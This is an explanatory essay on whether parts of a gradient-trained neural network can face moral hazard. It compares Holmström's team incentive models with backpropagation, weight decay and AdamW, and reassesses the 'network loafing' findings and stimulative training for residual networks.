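# Can the components of a gradient-trained network face moral hazard?

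## What moral hazard in a team requires, and how gradient training assigns credit

Moral hazard occurs when someone makes less effort than would be best for everyone concerned, because the effort is a burden to them and others can't observe it. In the usual example, a fully insured driver has less reason to take care, and the insurer can't watch them drive. Economists find the same problem in teams, where several people produce one result and divide what it earns.

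An artificial neural network also produces one result from many parts. Its parts are simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training changes the weights until the network does its task well. Whether moral hazard can arise among these parts depends on how closely the network resembles a human team.

Researchers have compared neurons to self-interested agents for decades. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) cites Klopf's *The hedonistic neuron* and a work by Barto on learning by "self-interested neuron-like computing elements". *Giving Up Control* (2020) treats each neuron as a learner that maximises its own reward and both competes and cooperates with its neighbours. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) notes that any neural network can be recast as a game with its units as players.

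Describing a network as a game among its components does not show that the components will shirk. A team member shirks when it supplies less effort than is best for the team because it benefits privately from doing less. Economics predicts shirking in teams of self-interested players, but a game can also give all its players the same payoff, in which case they have no conflict of interest.

### Effort, cost and pay

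Moral hazard requires both a conflict of interests and imperfect observation, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on the economics prize shared by Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström. For example, full insurance would do no harm if people took equal care whether or not they paid for accidents. And if the insurer could see every careless act, the policy could exclude losses from carelessness and cover the rest.

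*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) models moral hazard between one employer and one worker. Effort raises output but has a "direct disutility" for the worker, which gives the two parties different objectives. A footnote adds that a positive marginal cost of effort is essential. In the limiting case it describes, effort has no marginal cost up to a ceiling that it cannot exceed, so the worker works at the ceiling and the incentive problem disappears. Full observation of the worker's actions also removes the problem, because the employer can write a contract that penalises the wrong action.

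With several workers there is a further difficulty, which Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed. The model is short enough to state in full, here in the notation of Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on it. Each of *n* members chooses an effort *a*ᵢ. Together the efforts produce an output worth *x*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) in money. Effort costs member *i* the amount *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), the smallest payment that would induce that member to exert it. This is a private cost: it falls on one member and is left out of what guides the others. Effort is hidden, meaning that whoever sets the pay cannot observe it directly and sees only the total output. Pay can therefore depend on *x* alone. A sharing rule gives member *i* the amount *s*ᵢ(*x*), and the amounts must add up to the output:

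*s*₁(*x*) + … + *s*ₙ(*x*) = *x*.

Member *i* ends up with *s*ᵢ(*x*) − *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). The best efforts for the team as a whole maximize output minus everyone's costs, *x* − Σ*v*ᵢ.

Holmström showed that, under ordinary assumptions about output and cost, no rule that divides all of a team's output among its members makes the best effort levels an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no member gains by changing only their own effort. An outsider, such as an owner, can fix the incentives by running a pay scheme in which payments do not have to add up to the output.

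The temptation is easy to see. A member who slackens keeps the whole saving in cost and bears only part of the loss in output. Free-riding is a close relative: a member contributes less because the contributions of others already secure the shared result. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, restates the condition at the margin. Write *Y* for the team's output, *e*ᵢ for effort, *c*ᵢ for its cost and αᵢ for the member's share. Moral hazard arises when

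∂*Y*/∂*e*ᵢ > *c*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ) but αᵢ · ∂*Y*/∂*e*ᵢ < *c*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ).

In words, a little more effort would gain the team more than it costs the worker, but the worker's share of that gain is less than the cost. If an extra hour earns the team 10 and costs the worker 6, a worker who keeps only 5 of the 10 loses 1 by working it, even though the team as a whole, including the worker, gains 4.

Moral hazard in a team requires both the fractional share and the private cost. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered employees who receive a fixed salary plus some fraction of the organisation's payoff, and who bear no private cost from their decisions. Any positive fraction then gives them a reason to maximise the whole payoff, because whatever maximises two per cent of it also maximises all of it. Groves took the word "team" from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who used it for a group whose members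 may know different things but all pursue one objective. Members of such a common-interest team can still make mistakes or fail to coordinate, but there is no incentive problem because none of them gains by doing less than the team needs.

### Loss, gradient and exact credit

Which sort of team a network resembles depends on how training changes it. Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data. The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. If *w* is 2 and the input is 2, the network outputs 4. If the correct answer is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (4 − 6)² = 4.

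Training next computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight rose very slightly. Here it is −8, so raising the weight slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the derivative times the learning rate from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 2.4, the output becomes 4.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. Training repeats this step many times. A network with a billion weights has a billion derivatives, and the full list of them is the gradient. The gradient is shared because all the derivatives are of the same loss.

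The derivative is harder to compute for a weight deep inside a network, because the weight affects the loss only through the units that come after it. The chain rule gives the derivative by multiplying the rates of change along the path from the weight to the loss. Suppose the next unit's activity rises at twice the rate of the weight, the output rises at three times the rate of that activity, and the loss changes at −4 times the rate of the output. The weight's derivative is then 2 × 3 × (−4) = −24. If several paths lead from the weight to the loss, the derivative is the sum of their products. Backpropagation does this efficiently for every weight at once. It works back from the loss layer by layer, reusing the products from later layers when it reaches earlier ones.

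Ananthaswamy recounts in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* that the learning rules of the late 1950s worked only for single-layer networks. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) established back-propagation as the method for training networks with "hidden" units, which belong to neither the input nor the output. Standard deep learning still depends on it, according to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods.

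Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight on the current batch, which is the set of examples used for one step. This can be called exact credit, but it is exact only for that batch and for an infinitesimal change in each weight.

- A batch is only a sample, so its derivative differs somewhat from the derivative over all the data.
- A real step is not infinitesimal. In the example above, a learning rate of 0.3 would carry the weight from 2 to 4.4 and raise the loss from 4 to 7.84.
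- All the weights move at the same time, so changes that would each help alone can overshoot together.

Training can also stop where every derivative is zero, even though a much better setting of the weights exists. All of these problems can leave a network worse than it could be, but none of them involves a cost that falls on one weight but not the others.

Ananthaswamy describes an algorithm that apportions credit, or really blame, to each of a model's parameters. "Apportions" is a little misleading because it suggests dividing a fixed sum, as a team's sharing rule does when more pay for one member leaves less for the rest. But each weight's derivative is the rate at which the entire loss changes with that weight, and a large derivative for one weight doesn't make another's smaller. This is why two workers who split their output can stop short of the best effort, a problem that two weights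 descending the gradient of the same total don't have.

Backpropagation calculates how each unit affects the loss from the stored activity of every unit and the strength of every connection, so it does not have to infer each unit's contribution from the total. Some models of learning in the brain use much less information. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) describes schemes in which a neuron's activity fluctuates at random and learning correlates those fluctuations with changes in a global reward, which gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Such a neuron is somewhat like Holmström's worker, because the reward reflects the activity of all the neurons together. The noise makes learning slow and erratic, but without a private cost it does not consistently push the neuron toward contributing less.

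Pay and backpropagation can both be treated as answers to the problem of credit assignment. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay by Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of agency, defines this as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements". The strategy is made of interacting pieces, such as rules, people or the parts of a neural network, and the feedback shows how well the task is going. The definition is broad enough to include elections, wages and natural selection. According to Demski, backpropagation's achievement was to turn feedback on the whole into feedback for each piece in a theoretically sound way. Some early AI systems tried to do this by having their rules pay one another, but rules that contributed nothing accumulated money.

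### Four questions for every case

The component that might face moral hazard can be any part of a trained system: a weight, a layer, a branch, one member of an ensemble of networks, a policy that chooses actions, or a circuit, which is a group of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation. The economics and the account of training above lead to four questions about any such component.

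1. Does the training process adjust the component toward a payoff of its own?
2. Does the component bear a private cost?
3. Is its contribution hidden from whatever assigns credit?
4. Does the whole do worse, by the objective used in training, than it would if the component received full credit?

Moral hazard in the economist's sense requires a yes to all four questions. If even one answer is no, any problem needs a different explanation and probably a different remedy.

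A payoff counts as a member's own only when it differs from the objective of the whole by more than a change of scale. Groves's employee with a two per cent profit share still does best by maximising total profit. Likewise, lowering one layer's learning rate slows that layer, but it still descends the same loss.

Networks do contain things that look like private costs of effort, such as weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. But when the penalty is a term in the shared loss, that loss includes both the full penalty and any benefit the large weight brings. In Holmström's model, each worker bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit.

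Whether a component's contribution is hidden depends on what the process that assigns credit can measure, not on what people understand. Backpropagation computes the derivative for every weight in a circuit even when engineers have no idea what the circuit does, so a network can be opaque to its builders even though nothing in it is hidden from the training algorithm.

The comparison with full credit excludes harmless idleness. A component may contribute very little because another already does the same job equally well. If the loss would be no lower with both at work, the idle one is not shirking. The comparison also excludes ordinary failures of search. If a network settles at a poor solution under exact credit, every component already had full credit, so the network would have settled at the same solution in the full-credit case.

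Moral hazard in a team does not require the members to have minds. Groves remarked that an employee's compensation could be read as a "success indicator" instead of money. A number can be that indicator for a component with no desires, as long as some process adjusts the component according to the number. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, for example, treats units that follow a learning rule as players.

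Moral hazard also requires that the payoff assigned to an agent govern its choices, and Malenfant's experiments with whole language models show that it may not. Each model could either keep a reward for itself or give it up to uncover a hidden hazard that threatened another agent's choice. Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour, varied the amount given up and the model's share of the team reward, and calculated the share above which uncovering the hazard would raise the model's own payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the calculated share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 on a scale where 1 is the whole reward. Fable 5 did not switch, so the calculated payoff did not govern its choices. It uncovered the hazard in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it correctly identified the action with the higher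 payoff every time it was tested.

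## Two workers and two weights under pay and under gradient descent

The difference between pay and gradient descent already shows with two members and small numbers. Two workers choose efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂ and together produce an output worth *x* = *a*₁ + *a*₂. Effort costs each of them *a*ᵢ²/2, so the first bit of effort is almost free and every further bit costs more than the one before. The surplus is the output minus both costs:

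*a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₁²/2 − *a*₂²/2.

A small increase in *a*ᵢ raises output at a rate of 1 and cost at a rate of *a*ᵢ, so it raises the surplus as long as *a*ᵢ is below 1. When both efforts are 1, output is 2, each cost is 0.5 and the surplus is 1, which is the maximum.

### Partners who split the output

If the workers divide the output equally, each receives (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 and bears the full cost of their own effort. Extra effort now raises a worker's income at a rate of only 1/2, so each stops at an effort of 1/2. Output is then 1, the costs are 0.125 each and the surplus is 0.75.

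Neither worker can avoid this by trusting the other. The table shows one worker's income minus cost when each worker can choose between two levels of effort.

| | Partner's effort is 1 | Partner's effort is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own effort is 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Own effort is 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Each worker is better off working at 1/2, whatever the partner does. Both therefore end with 0.375, although each would have 0.5 if both worked at 1.

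Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. If one worker receives 80% of the output, that worker works at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and the surplus falls to 0.66. Adding partners also widens the gap between the actual surplus and the best possible one. Ten equal partners would each work at 0.1 and produce a surplus of 0.95, while the best efforts would produce 5.

### Weights on a shared loss

Replace the two workers with two weights and let the loss be the surplus with its sign reversed:

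*L* = −(*a*₁ + *a*₂) + (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2.

The derivative of this loss with respect to each weight is *a*ᵢ − 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent moves each weight half of the remaining distance to 1 at every step. The table follows two weights that start at zero and two partners who adjust their efforts by gradient steps with the same learning rate. Each partner follows the gradient of their own income minus their own cost.

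| Step | Each weight | Surplus | Each partner's effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.938 | 0.375 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.438 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.469 | 0.718 |

After one step the weights are at 0.5, where the partners will end up. The derivative there is still −0.5, so the weights keep rising.

The partners' columns show that gradient steps do not prevent shirking by themselves. The outcome depends on the function that each step differentiates. *From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) describes a similar trial with a textbook model of two rival firms that each choose how much to produce. Hedges replaced each firm's best choice with a single gradient step, and repeated steps converged rapidly to the market equilibrium, which two self-interested firms would also reach by calculation.

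The conditions in Border's notes on Holmström's model make the difference exact. Write *D*ᵢ*x* for the marginal product, the rate at which output rises with member *i*'s effort, and *v*ᵢ′ for the rate at which that member's cost rises. The surplus is at its highest when, for every member,

*D*ᵢ*x* − *v*ᵢ′ = 0.

A partner whose pay rises at a rate *s*ᵢ′ with total output stops instead where

*s*ᵢ′ · *D*ᵢ*x* − *v*ᵢ′ = 0.

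Gradient descent moves a weight by the left side of the first equation times the learning rate. In the example, the left side is 1 − *a*ᵢ for a weight and 1/2 − *a*ᵢ for a partner. The two conditions agree only if every partner's rate *s*ᵢ′ is 1. Two partners cannot both have a rate of 1, because their pay adds up to the output and so their rates add up to 1.

Border calls this argument a "fake proof", because a pay rule could have jumps or kinks where no rate exists. The full proof uses a small cut in effort instead. Suppose one worker cuts effort from 1 to 0.9. This saves the worker 0.095 and lowers output by 0.1. Since nobody can tell which worker slackened, the rule has to cut each worker's pay by at least 0.095 to deter both, or at least 0.19 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1, so a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces cannot cut pay by that much.

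A gradient has no budget to balance, so both derivatives can contain the full marginal product of 1.

A business can imitate this with an outside owner who pays each worker the entire output minus a fixed fee of 1. If both workers put in an effort of 1, output is 2 and each receives 1, so the owner keeps nothing. If one worker cuts effort to 0.9, output falls to 1.9 and each worker's pay to 0.9, so the owner keeps the remaining 0.1. Both workers now choose an effort of 1, even though each still bears a private cost.

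Border's own example is a cruder scheme that pays everyone a bonus if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. In the two-worker case, a bonus of 0.9 each for an output of 2 would be enough. But the scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which neither works, because producing 2 alone would cost a worker 2 and earn 0.9.

### Partners without a private cost

Moral hazard also disappears if each partner keeps a half share but no longer bears the cost of their effort alone. Suppose the business covers the cost of effort out of its revenue and each partner receives half the surplus. The derivative of each partner's payoff with respect to their own effort is then (1 − *a*ᵢ)/2, which is zero at an effort of 1, so both work at the best level.

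This is the profit-sharing result from Groves, in which any positive share is enough. Groves assumes that a best joint plan exists and that each employee's part in it is the only best reply to everyone else's, so no employee gains by departing from the plan.

The organisation's head needs to know only the final payoff to run a profit-sharing scheme. Groves compares this with an ordinary wage that employees lose for doing the wrong thing. To pay that wage correctly, the head must know what every employee did and what each should have done. But under profit-sharing, everyone shares the loss when one employee chooses badly.

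The size of the share does matter in practice. In a footnote, Groves grants that a larger share might motivate people more strongly, but sets this aside because economic theory usually assumes that a producer will pursue even an extra penny. In gradient descent, the size of the share affects how fast a weight moves. With a learning rate of 0.5, a weight that followed 2% of the surplus would reach only 0.039 after four steps, compared with 0.938 if it followed the full surplus. Someone who stopped training there might think the weight idle, but with more steps it would continue toward 1. A partner who bears a private cost and receives half the output stays at 1/2 however long the partnership lasts.

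Partners who split the whole surplus are a common-interest team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Radner (2018) describes the members of a team as decision-makers who control different variables and may act on different information. Team theory is about who should control what, who should know what, and which decision rules are then efficient. The weights of a network fit Radner's description fairly well. Each weight is a separate variable, the architecture determines which signals it acts on, and backpropagation supplies the information about how to change it.

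### Weight decay as a cost of effort

The cost *a*ᵢ²/2 is also standard in machine learning. In its simplest form, weight decay adds half the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the loss. The two weights in the example have this penalty, with λ equal to 1. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a step of plain gradient descent on the penalised loss is the same as shrinking every weight by a fixed percentage, which is the decay in the name, and then taking the ordinary gradient step. At a learning rate of 0.5, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25, gains 0.5 from the output term and ends at 0.75, as in the table.

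Training on the shared loss balances the whole decay penalty against the whole benefit, although the penalty looks private because its derivative with respect to one weight depends only on that weight. Decay would act as a private cost only if it were balanced against less than the full benefit, as can happen in models that penalize each neuron separately for the resources it uses.

Weight decay can nevertheless produce behaviour that looks like free-riding. Suppose two weights are trained to add up to 1, and the loss is the squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of their squares. If the first weight starts at 1 and the second at 0, the error is zero and the loss is 0.05. Decay then shrinks the first weight, which creates an error, and the gradient raises the second weight to reduce it. Both end at about 0.49. The first weight appears to be free-riding because it contributes less while the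 second makes up most of the difference. But the loss has fallen by about half, to 0.024, because two medium-sized weights have a smaller penalty than one large one.

There is a more awkward complication. The partners' outcome is also the minimum of a loss that two weights could share:

−(*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 + (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2.

This is the earlier loss with output counted at half its value. Its derivative is *a*ᵢ − 1/2, so weights trained on it match the partners' column in the table at every step. Doubling the loss does not move its minimum and gives the original output term with λ = 2. The same numbers can therefore describe two partners who shirk or two weights trained on the full output with decay twice as strong as it should be.

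The partnership is what game theory calls a potential game. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* that in such a game, a single function tracks how each player's loss changes when that player alone acts differently. Gradient steps on the separate losses then amount to gradient descent on that function. For the partnership, the function is the loss with half-weighted output. So showing that a set of components descends some common function is not enough. The function also has to be the objective of the whole, which for the partners is the surplus.

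The two cases differ when the team grows. With a third equal partner, each partner's share and effort fall to 1/3, but adding a third weight under the same decay leaves the first two at 1/2. The remedies also differ, since an engineer who finds the decay too strong can lower λ, while a partnership has to change who receives what.

A worker's fatigue also differs from the penalty on a weight because it exists whether or not the pay rule includes it, and it has to be counted when working out what is best for the team. Somebody added the penalty to the training rule, and it has no existence outside that rule. Weight decay can be too strong for its designers' goals, such as good performance on new data, but reducing it does not leave the weight worse off.

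### When decay is outside the loss

All this assumes plain gradient descent. Many large networks instead train with AdamW, which needs a separate check. Its predecessor, Adam, rescales each weight's gradient by dividing a running average of the weight's recent derivatives by the square root of a running average of their squares. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that adding a penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights directly are equivalent under plain gradient descent, once the learning rate is taken into account. They are not equivalent under Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's derivative along with the rest of the gradient. AdamW leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights directly.

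Wang and Ning (2026), in *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW*, analyse a version of the algorithm in which the steps are infinitely small. A weight *w*ᵢ at rest satisfies

∂ᵢ*F* + λ(ε + √*S*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ = 0.

Here *F* is the loss without decay, ∂ᵢ*F* is its derivative with respect to the weight, *S*ᵢ is the average of the squared derivative over batches, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under plain decay the second term would be λ*w*ᵢ. AdamW in effect penalizes the size of each weight at a different rate, which is higher where the derivatives are large or erratic.

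In the two-weight example, let λ be 1 and ignore ε. If the output term has a derivative of −1 on every batch, *S*ᵢ is 1 and the weight rests at 1, as before. Now suppose the second weight is useful on only one batch in four, where its derivative is −4, and has a derivative of zero on the rest. The average is still −1, so the weight adds just as much on average, but *S*₂ is 4 because its usefulness is concentrated in fewer batches. The weight therefore rests at 1/2, the same level as the shirking partner.

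Dividing the equation by the term in brackets gives it the form of a partner's condition, with a fraction of the weight's marginal product set against the full penalty on its size. This brings AdamW closer to moral hazard than plain gradient descent. But the fraction does not come from splitting a budget, and one weight's fraction can rise without lowering another's. The weight's contribution is not hidden either, because AdamW already has a running estimate of the average derivative when it divides by the second quantity. The discount therefore comes from the update rule, not from difficulty in telling what each weight contributed.

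When there is no variation between batches, the penalty on a weight's size becomes a ceiling. *S*ᵢ is the square of the derivative, so, ignoring ε again, the equation holds only if the derivative is zero or the weight's size is 1/λ. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves the corresponding result for the algorithm with ordinary finite steps. If AdamW trains on the full dataset and converges, then under fairly mild conditions on its settings it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss with no weight larger in size than 1/λ. The limiting case in Holmström's 1979 footnote similarly has a ceiling on effort.

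The convergence condition matters here because AdamW does not always converge. Wang and Ning constructed a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with three weights and a single minimum, and AdamW never settles on this loss for any sufficiently small amount of decay. In their simulations, the weights trace nearly closed loops around a nearby resting point. They keep moving because their movement changes the variation between batches, which in turn changes the penalty on each weight. So AdamW does not always descend a single function, even though all the weights share the same underlying loss. The paper also shows, for a broad class of losses, that weaker decay keeps the long-run motion closer to the points where the original loss is flat.

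Chen and colleagues remove the distortion with a small change to the code, which applies decay to a weight only when the optimiser's own step is not enlarging that weight. Decay then never opposes a step taken to reduce the loss, and they prove for several optimisers that training moves towards the flat points of the original loss. Once training reaches these points, decay continues to shrink the weights where it can do so without leaving the set of such points. In language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters, the change generally lowered the final loss on held-out text. Ordinary decay therefore did some harm in these models, and applying the same rule to every weight reduced that harm without identifying which weights had been contributing too little.

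### Networks written as games

Several formal results model a neural network as a game. In *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, each unit is a player whose move is to set the weights on its incoming connections. Each player's loss is the loss of the entire network, so all the players have the same payoff and their interests don't compete.

The construction also shows that, in a network without nonlinearities trained on squared error, each unit fits the part of the target left unexplained by the paths that bypass it. If the other units already fit the whole target, the unit's best response is to contribute nothing. This resembles free-riding, except that the unit saves nothing by it and the network's error does not rise.

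Units can also become inactive in a more harmful way. A common type, the rectifier, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and backpropagation then sends it no error signal. If that happens on every example, the unit's weights permanently stop changing. The paper acknowledges that this looks like a loophole for the players, since a unit that is never active can never do badly by its own measure, but argues that units do not control when they are active and that the problem is mild in practice. A permanently inactive unit may waste capacity, but it received no payoff for becoming inactive.

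*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) gives a more complete translation for networks with smooth, convex activation functions. A "protagonist" at each unit chooses that unit's incoming weights, and all the protagonists receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss. Other players have different aims, but they choose straight-line approximations to the loss and the activation functions rather than weights, and computing their best replies amounts to backpropagation. The game's equilibria correspond one to one with the points where the training problem's first-order conditions hold. When the weights are unconstrained, these are the points where every derivative is zero.

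Their experiments also show that inactive weights need not harm a network's performance. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with regret matching, a method from game theory that shifts each player toward the choices that would have done better so far. In a network with three layers of weights, regret matching set 32%, 26% and 63% of the weights in the successive layers to zero, so most of the last layer's weights contributed nothing. The network still made fewer errors on new digits than the same architecture trained by standard methods.

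In Hedges's translation, each parameter behaves as though a separate player controlled it. The player's "best response" is whatever new value the training rule produces, and it need not maximise a payoff. Hedges also notes that a player in a game is told in full what would have followed from other choices, whereas a learner receives only the correct answer for the current example.

A conflict of interest requires some change that benefits one player and harms another. In a simple example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one player controls *x* and tries to lower *xy*, while the other controls *y* and tries to raise it. Gradient steps then circle the equilibrium, and no single loss measures progress. Two networks trained against each other can behave this way. Weights trained on a common loss have no such conflict, because a change that lowers the loss for one lowers it for all.

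### What an exact derivative leaves out

Identical payoffs do not guarantee a good result, partly because a derivative measures only the effect of a small change in a weight, and it can be zero even when the weight contributes a lot. When both weights in the example have reached 1, both derivatives are zero, yet deleting one of the weights would cut the surplus from 1 to 0.5.

It also misses gains that depend on several weights changing together. Take a network that multiplies its input by three weights in turn. The input and the target are both 1, and the loss is

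(1 − *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃)² + 0.05(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²).

With all three weights at zero, the loss is 1 and every derivative is zero. Raising one weight alone would increase the loss, because the product would remain zero and the penalty would grow. Raising all three to 1 would reduce the loss to 0.15. If the weights start equal and below about 0.05, small gradient steps shrink them to zero, but if they start somewhat higher, they climb to about 0.98.

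The weights at zero are in a game-theoretic equilibrium, since none of them can lower the loss alone. They are stuck in a poor local optimum, which is better than every point near it but worse than some point further away. Schuurmans and Zinkevich note that their protagonists can interfere with one another even though they share a goal, and they do not expect training to find the best joint solution.

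Starting from the good solution distinguishes a poor local optimum from shirking. If the three weights start close to 0.98, gradient descent keeps them there, so better starting values may cure the failure to find that solution. If the two partners start at efforts of 1, each moves back toward 1/2 because each gains by working less, so a better starting point does not help them.

Under plain gradient descent with weight decay, a weight that is useful on one batch in four shrinks between those batches and grows back when one arrives. With small steps these changes average out, and the weight stays near the value that suits the whole dataset. But if the training data contain no example on which the weight would help, its benefit never enters the gradient and decay shrinks it to zero. The network may then fail when such an example appears in use. The weight had already received credit for its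 full effect on the training loss, and that loss would have been higher had the weight stayed large.

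## Subnetworks said to loaf and ensemble members said to collude

All the weights of a network share one loss, but researchers have described larger parts of networks in terms used for human groups. One paper reports that subnetworks loaf when they work inside a larger network. Another reports collusion in ensembles, which are sets of networks whose predictions are averaged. Both effects are real and repeatable, but they amount to moral hazard only if some part saves or gains something by contributing less.

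### Subnetworks cut out of a larger network

A residual network consists of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. Because the input also travels around each block, engineers can skip a block in a trained network and still get an output. A network with *n* blocks therefore contains about 2ⁿ subnetworks, one for each choice of blocks to keep, and some researchers regard the whole network as a kind of ensemble of them.

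Ye, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulative Training of Residual Networks*, measured how well such subnetworks perform on their own. They tested ResNets, a standard family of residual networks for classifying images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. A ResNet-32 trained alone classified 92.63% of the test images correctly, while one taken from a trained ResNet-56 classified 46.80% correctly. A ResNet-20 scored 55.28% when taken from a ResNet-32 and 23.17% when taken from a ResNet-56.

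Social psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a group than they would alone, and some studies find more of it in larger groups. Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their results and named it "network loafing", though in a footnote they call the term "just a loose analogy". They found the same drop in DenseNets, a related design. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, a DenseNet-121 scored 74.86% alone and 11.57% inside a DenseNet-201.

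A loafer contributes little to the group, but these experiments measure how well a part performs once the rest is removed, which can be very different. Suppose a network has two blocks, the correct answer is 10 and the signal starts at 0. The first block adds 16 and the second subtracts 6, so the network is right. Without the second block the output is 16, an error of 6, whereas the first block trained alone would have learned to add 10. The first block therefore looks like a loafer by this measure. But without it the output would be −6, an error of 16, so the network depends on it more than on the second block.

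A simpler explanation for the low scores is that nobody had trained the subnetworks to work alone. In ordinary training, the loss measures only the output of the complete network. The later layers, including the one that picks a category, adapt to the signal that all the blocks produce together. When some blocks are missing, these layers receive signals unlike any they received in training. Before each test, Ye and colleagues recalibrated the steps that rescale signals to a typical size but did not retrain the weights.

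The apparent effect of group size may have the same cause. A ResNet-20 has 9 blocks, a ResNet-32 has 15 and a ResNet-56 has 27. Extracting a ResNet-20 from a ResNet-32 therefore removes 40% of the blocks, and the extracted network's accuracy is 55.28%. Extracting a ResNet-32 from a ResNet-56 removes 44% and gives 46.80%, while extracting a ResNet-20 from a ResNet-56 removes 67% and gives 23.17%. Accuracy falls as more of the network is removed, as one would expect of any system whose parts depend on one another.

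The subnetworks also saved no computation by contributing less, because a block performs the same arithmetic whether or not its output is useful. No term in the training loss rewarded one subnetwork for leaving work to the others.

More recent work supports the simpler explanation. *Progressive Supernet Training for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) reports tests of an image generator using only some of its layers. The tests measure quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Cutting the trained generator to a depth of 16 raised its FID from 1.95 to 5.42, and at depths of 2 and 4 the FID exceeded 130. After further training that included the shallow versions, even the shallowest reached between 2.28 and 2.97. The full generator did not improve, and its FID ended between 1.96 and 2.14, depending on which shallow version was trained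 with it.

Subnetworks that do receive training score almost as well as they do when trained on their own. *TAS-LoRA* (2026) examines a method for choosing among many transformer designs, in which all the candidates share one set of weights and take part in training. Five of these candidates scored 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower than the same designs trained separately, compared with a gap of about 46 points for the ResNet-32. *TAS-LoRA* attributes its candidates' lower scores to the shared weights, which have to learn generic features that suit every candidate.

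### Extra supervision for subnetworks

Psychologists recommend two remedies for social loafing: holding each person accountable and giving the group a common goal. Ye and colleagues imitated both in a method they named stimulative training. At every step, the method picks a subnetwork at random and adds a second term to the loss:

loss = CE(whole network, correct label) + λ · KL(whole network, subnetwork).

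CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct category. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the subnetwork's probabilities differ from those of the whole network. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The method skips only the last blocks in each stage of the network, to keep the number of possible subnetworks manageable.

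Stimulative training raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50's subnetworks on ImageNet from 39.46% to 73.3%. The whole network's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.22%, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 76.53% to 81.06%. Training took about 1.4 times as long. The networks also became much more robust to damage. Deleting four layers from a conventionally trained MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, could lower its accuracy by more than 35 points, but after stimulative training no deletion lowered it by more than about 3 points.

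The fact that a remedy for loafing helped suggests that the subnetworks had been loafing, but a comparison of several methods by Ye and colleagues, on a MobileNetV3 with CIFAR-100, doesn't fit that explanation. If weak subnetworks had been holding back the whole network, methods that strengthened them should have helped the network most, and methods that weakened them should have hurt it.

| Training method | Accuracy of whole network | Average accuracy of subnetworks |
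|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.39% | 55.26% |
| Extra loss at each stage | 78.59% | 54.82% |
| Extra loss at each layer | 78.77% | 59.18% |
| Stochastic depth | 78.43% | 70.72% |
| Self-distillation | 79.59% | 50.39% |
| Stimulative training | 81.07% | 80.01% |

Self-distillation, which uses a network's deeper layers to train its shallower ones, raised the full network's accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered that of its subnetworks by almost 5. Stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training, raised the subnetworks' accuracy by more than 15 points and the full network's by only 1. Stimulative training did best on both measures, so both accuracies can rise together, but the self-distillation result shows that a network can also improve while its subnetworks get worse.

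The follow-up paper, *Stimulative Training++* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2023), offers similar evidence. It calls the term loafing "metaphorical" and reports the effect in vision transformers too. Its improved method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.70% to 80.50%, but the original remedy accounts for only 0.86 of those 3.80 points. Most of the rest came from giving the subnetworks smaller images and from comparing outputs without regard to how confident each network was. Before that second change, supervising several subnetworks at each step had generally made the whole network worse.

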